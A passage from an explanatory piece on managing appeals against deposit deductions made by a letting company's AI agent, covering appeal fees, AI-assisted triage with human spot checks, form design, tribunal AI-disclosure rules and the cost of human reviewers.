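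The deposit example shows how hard it is to set the right fee. Suppose a tenant has a 12 per cent chance of recovering €600, and the company refunds her fee F if she wins. She gains on average by appealing as long as

0.12 × €600 > 0.88 × F

so F would have to exceed about €82 to discourage her. Ms Keane, who has a strong case, may not have €82 to spare, because the company is holding her €600. It should charge nothing.

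Triage with AI looks more promising if the software can't reject anyone. The software can pull the argument out of a 20-page letter, match it to the photographs and group appeals that raise the same fault. Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges, mostly for a single step. These cases show that triage is practical, but there is little evidence on how many good appeals it misses. The company can measure this by having a person read 20 randomly chosen appeals from those the software ranks weakest.

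A better form may help as much as triage. The letter to Ms Keane asks for a sentence and the form lists common grounds, so neither gives her a reason to send 20 pages. The Fair Work Commission has moved its unfair dismissal process online, partly in response to AI-written applications (McNamara, *AI, admin, and accessibility*, 2026). Since October 2026 it has also required people to disclose when and how they used AI, check that their documents are correct, and make sure that witness statements reflect the witness's own knowledge and words (Fair Work Commission, *Use of AI in Commission cases*, 2026). The rule about witness statements makes sense where a case depends on someone's memory. A letting company has less need for disclosure, because photo 11 shows the stain regardless of who wrote the appeal.

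Adding staff is the most reliable solution, and it needn't be expensive for a company. At €30 each, 80 reviews cost €2,400 a year and 320 cost €9,600, compared with €480,000 in deductions if the average is €600. External review could cost more, about €25,000 if the ombudsman charges €100 per case and the company forwards all 251 appeals it doesn't grant. The company could save money by forwarding a case only when the tenant ticks a box, but some tenants with good cases would then drop out.

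Federal courts can't appoint more judges without an act of Congress, and they can't turn cases away. The letting company has more control over its caseload, since its own agent makes the decisions that people appeal. If reviewers fall more than 10 working days behind, the company can stop the agent from making new deductions until they catch up. In the meantime, it can return deposits in full or have employees decide. The burden of slow appeals would then fall on the company, which can hire another reviewer, instead of on tenants waiting for their money.
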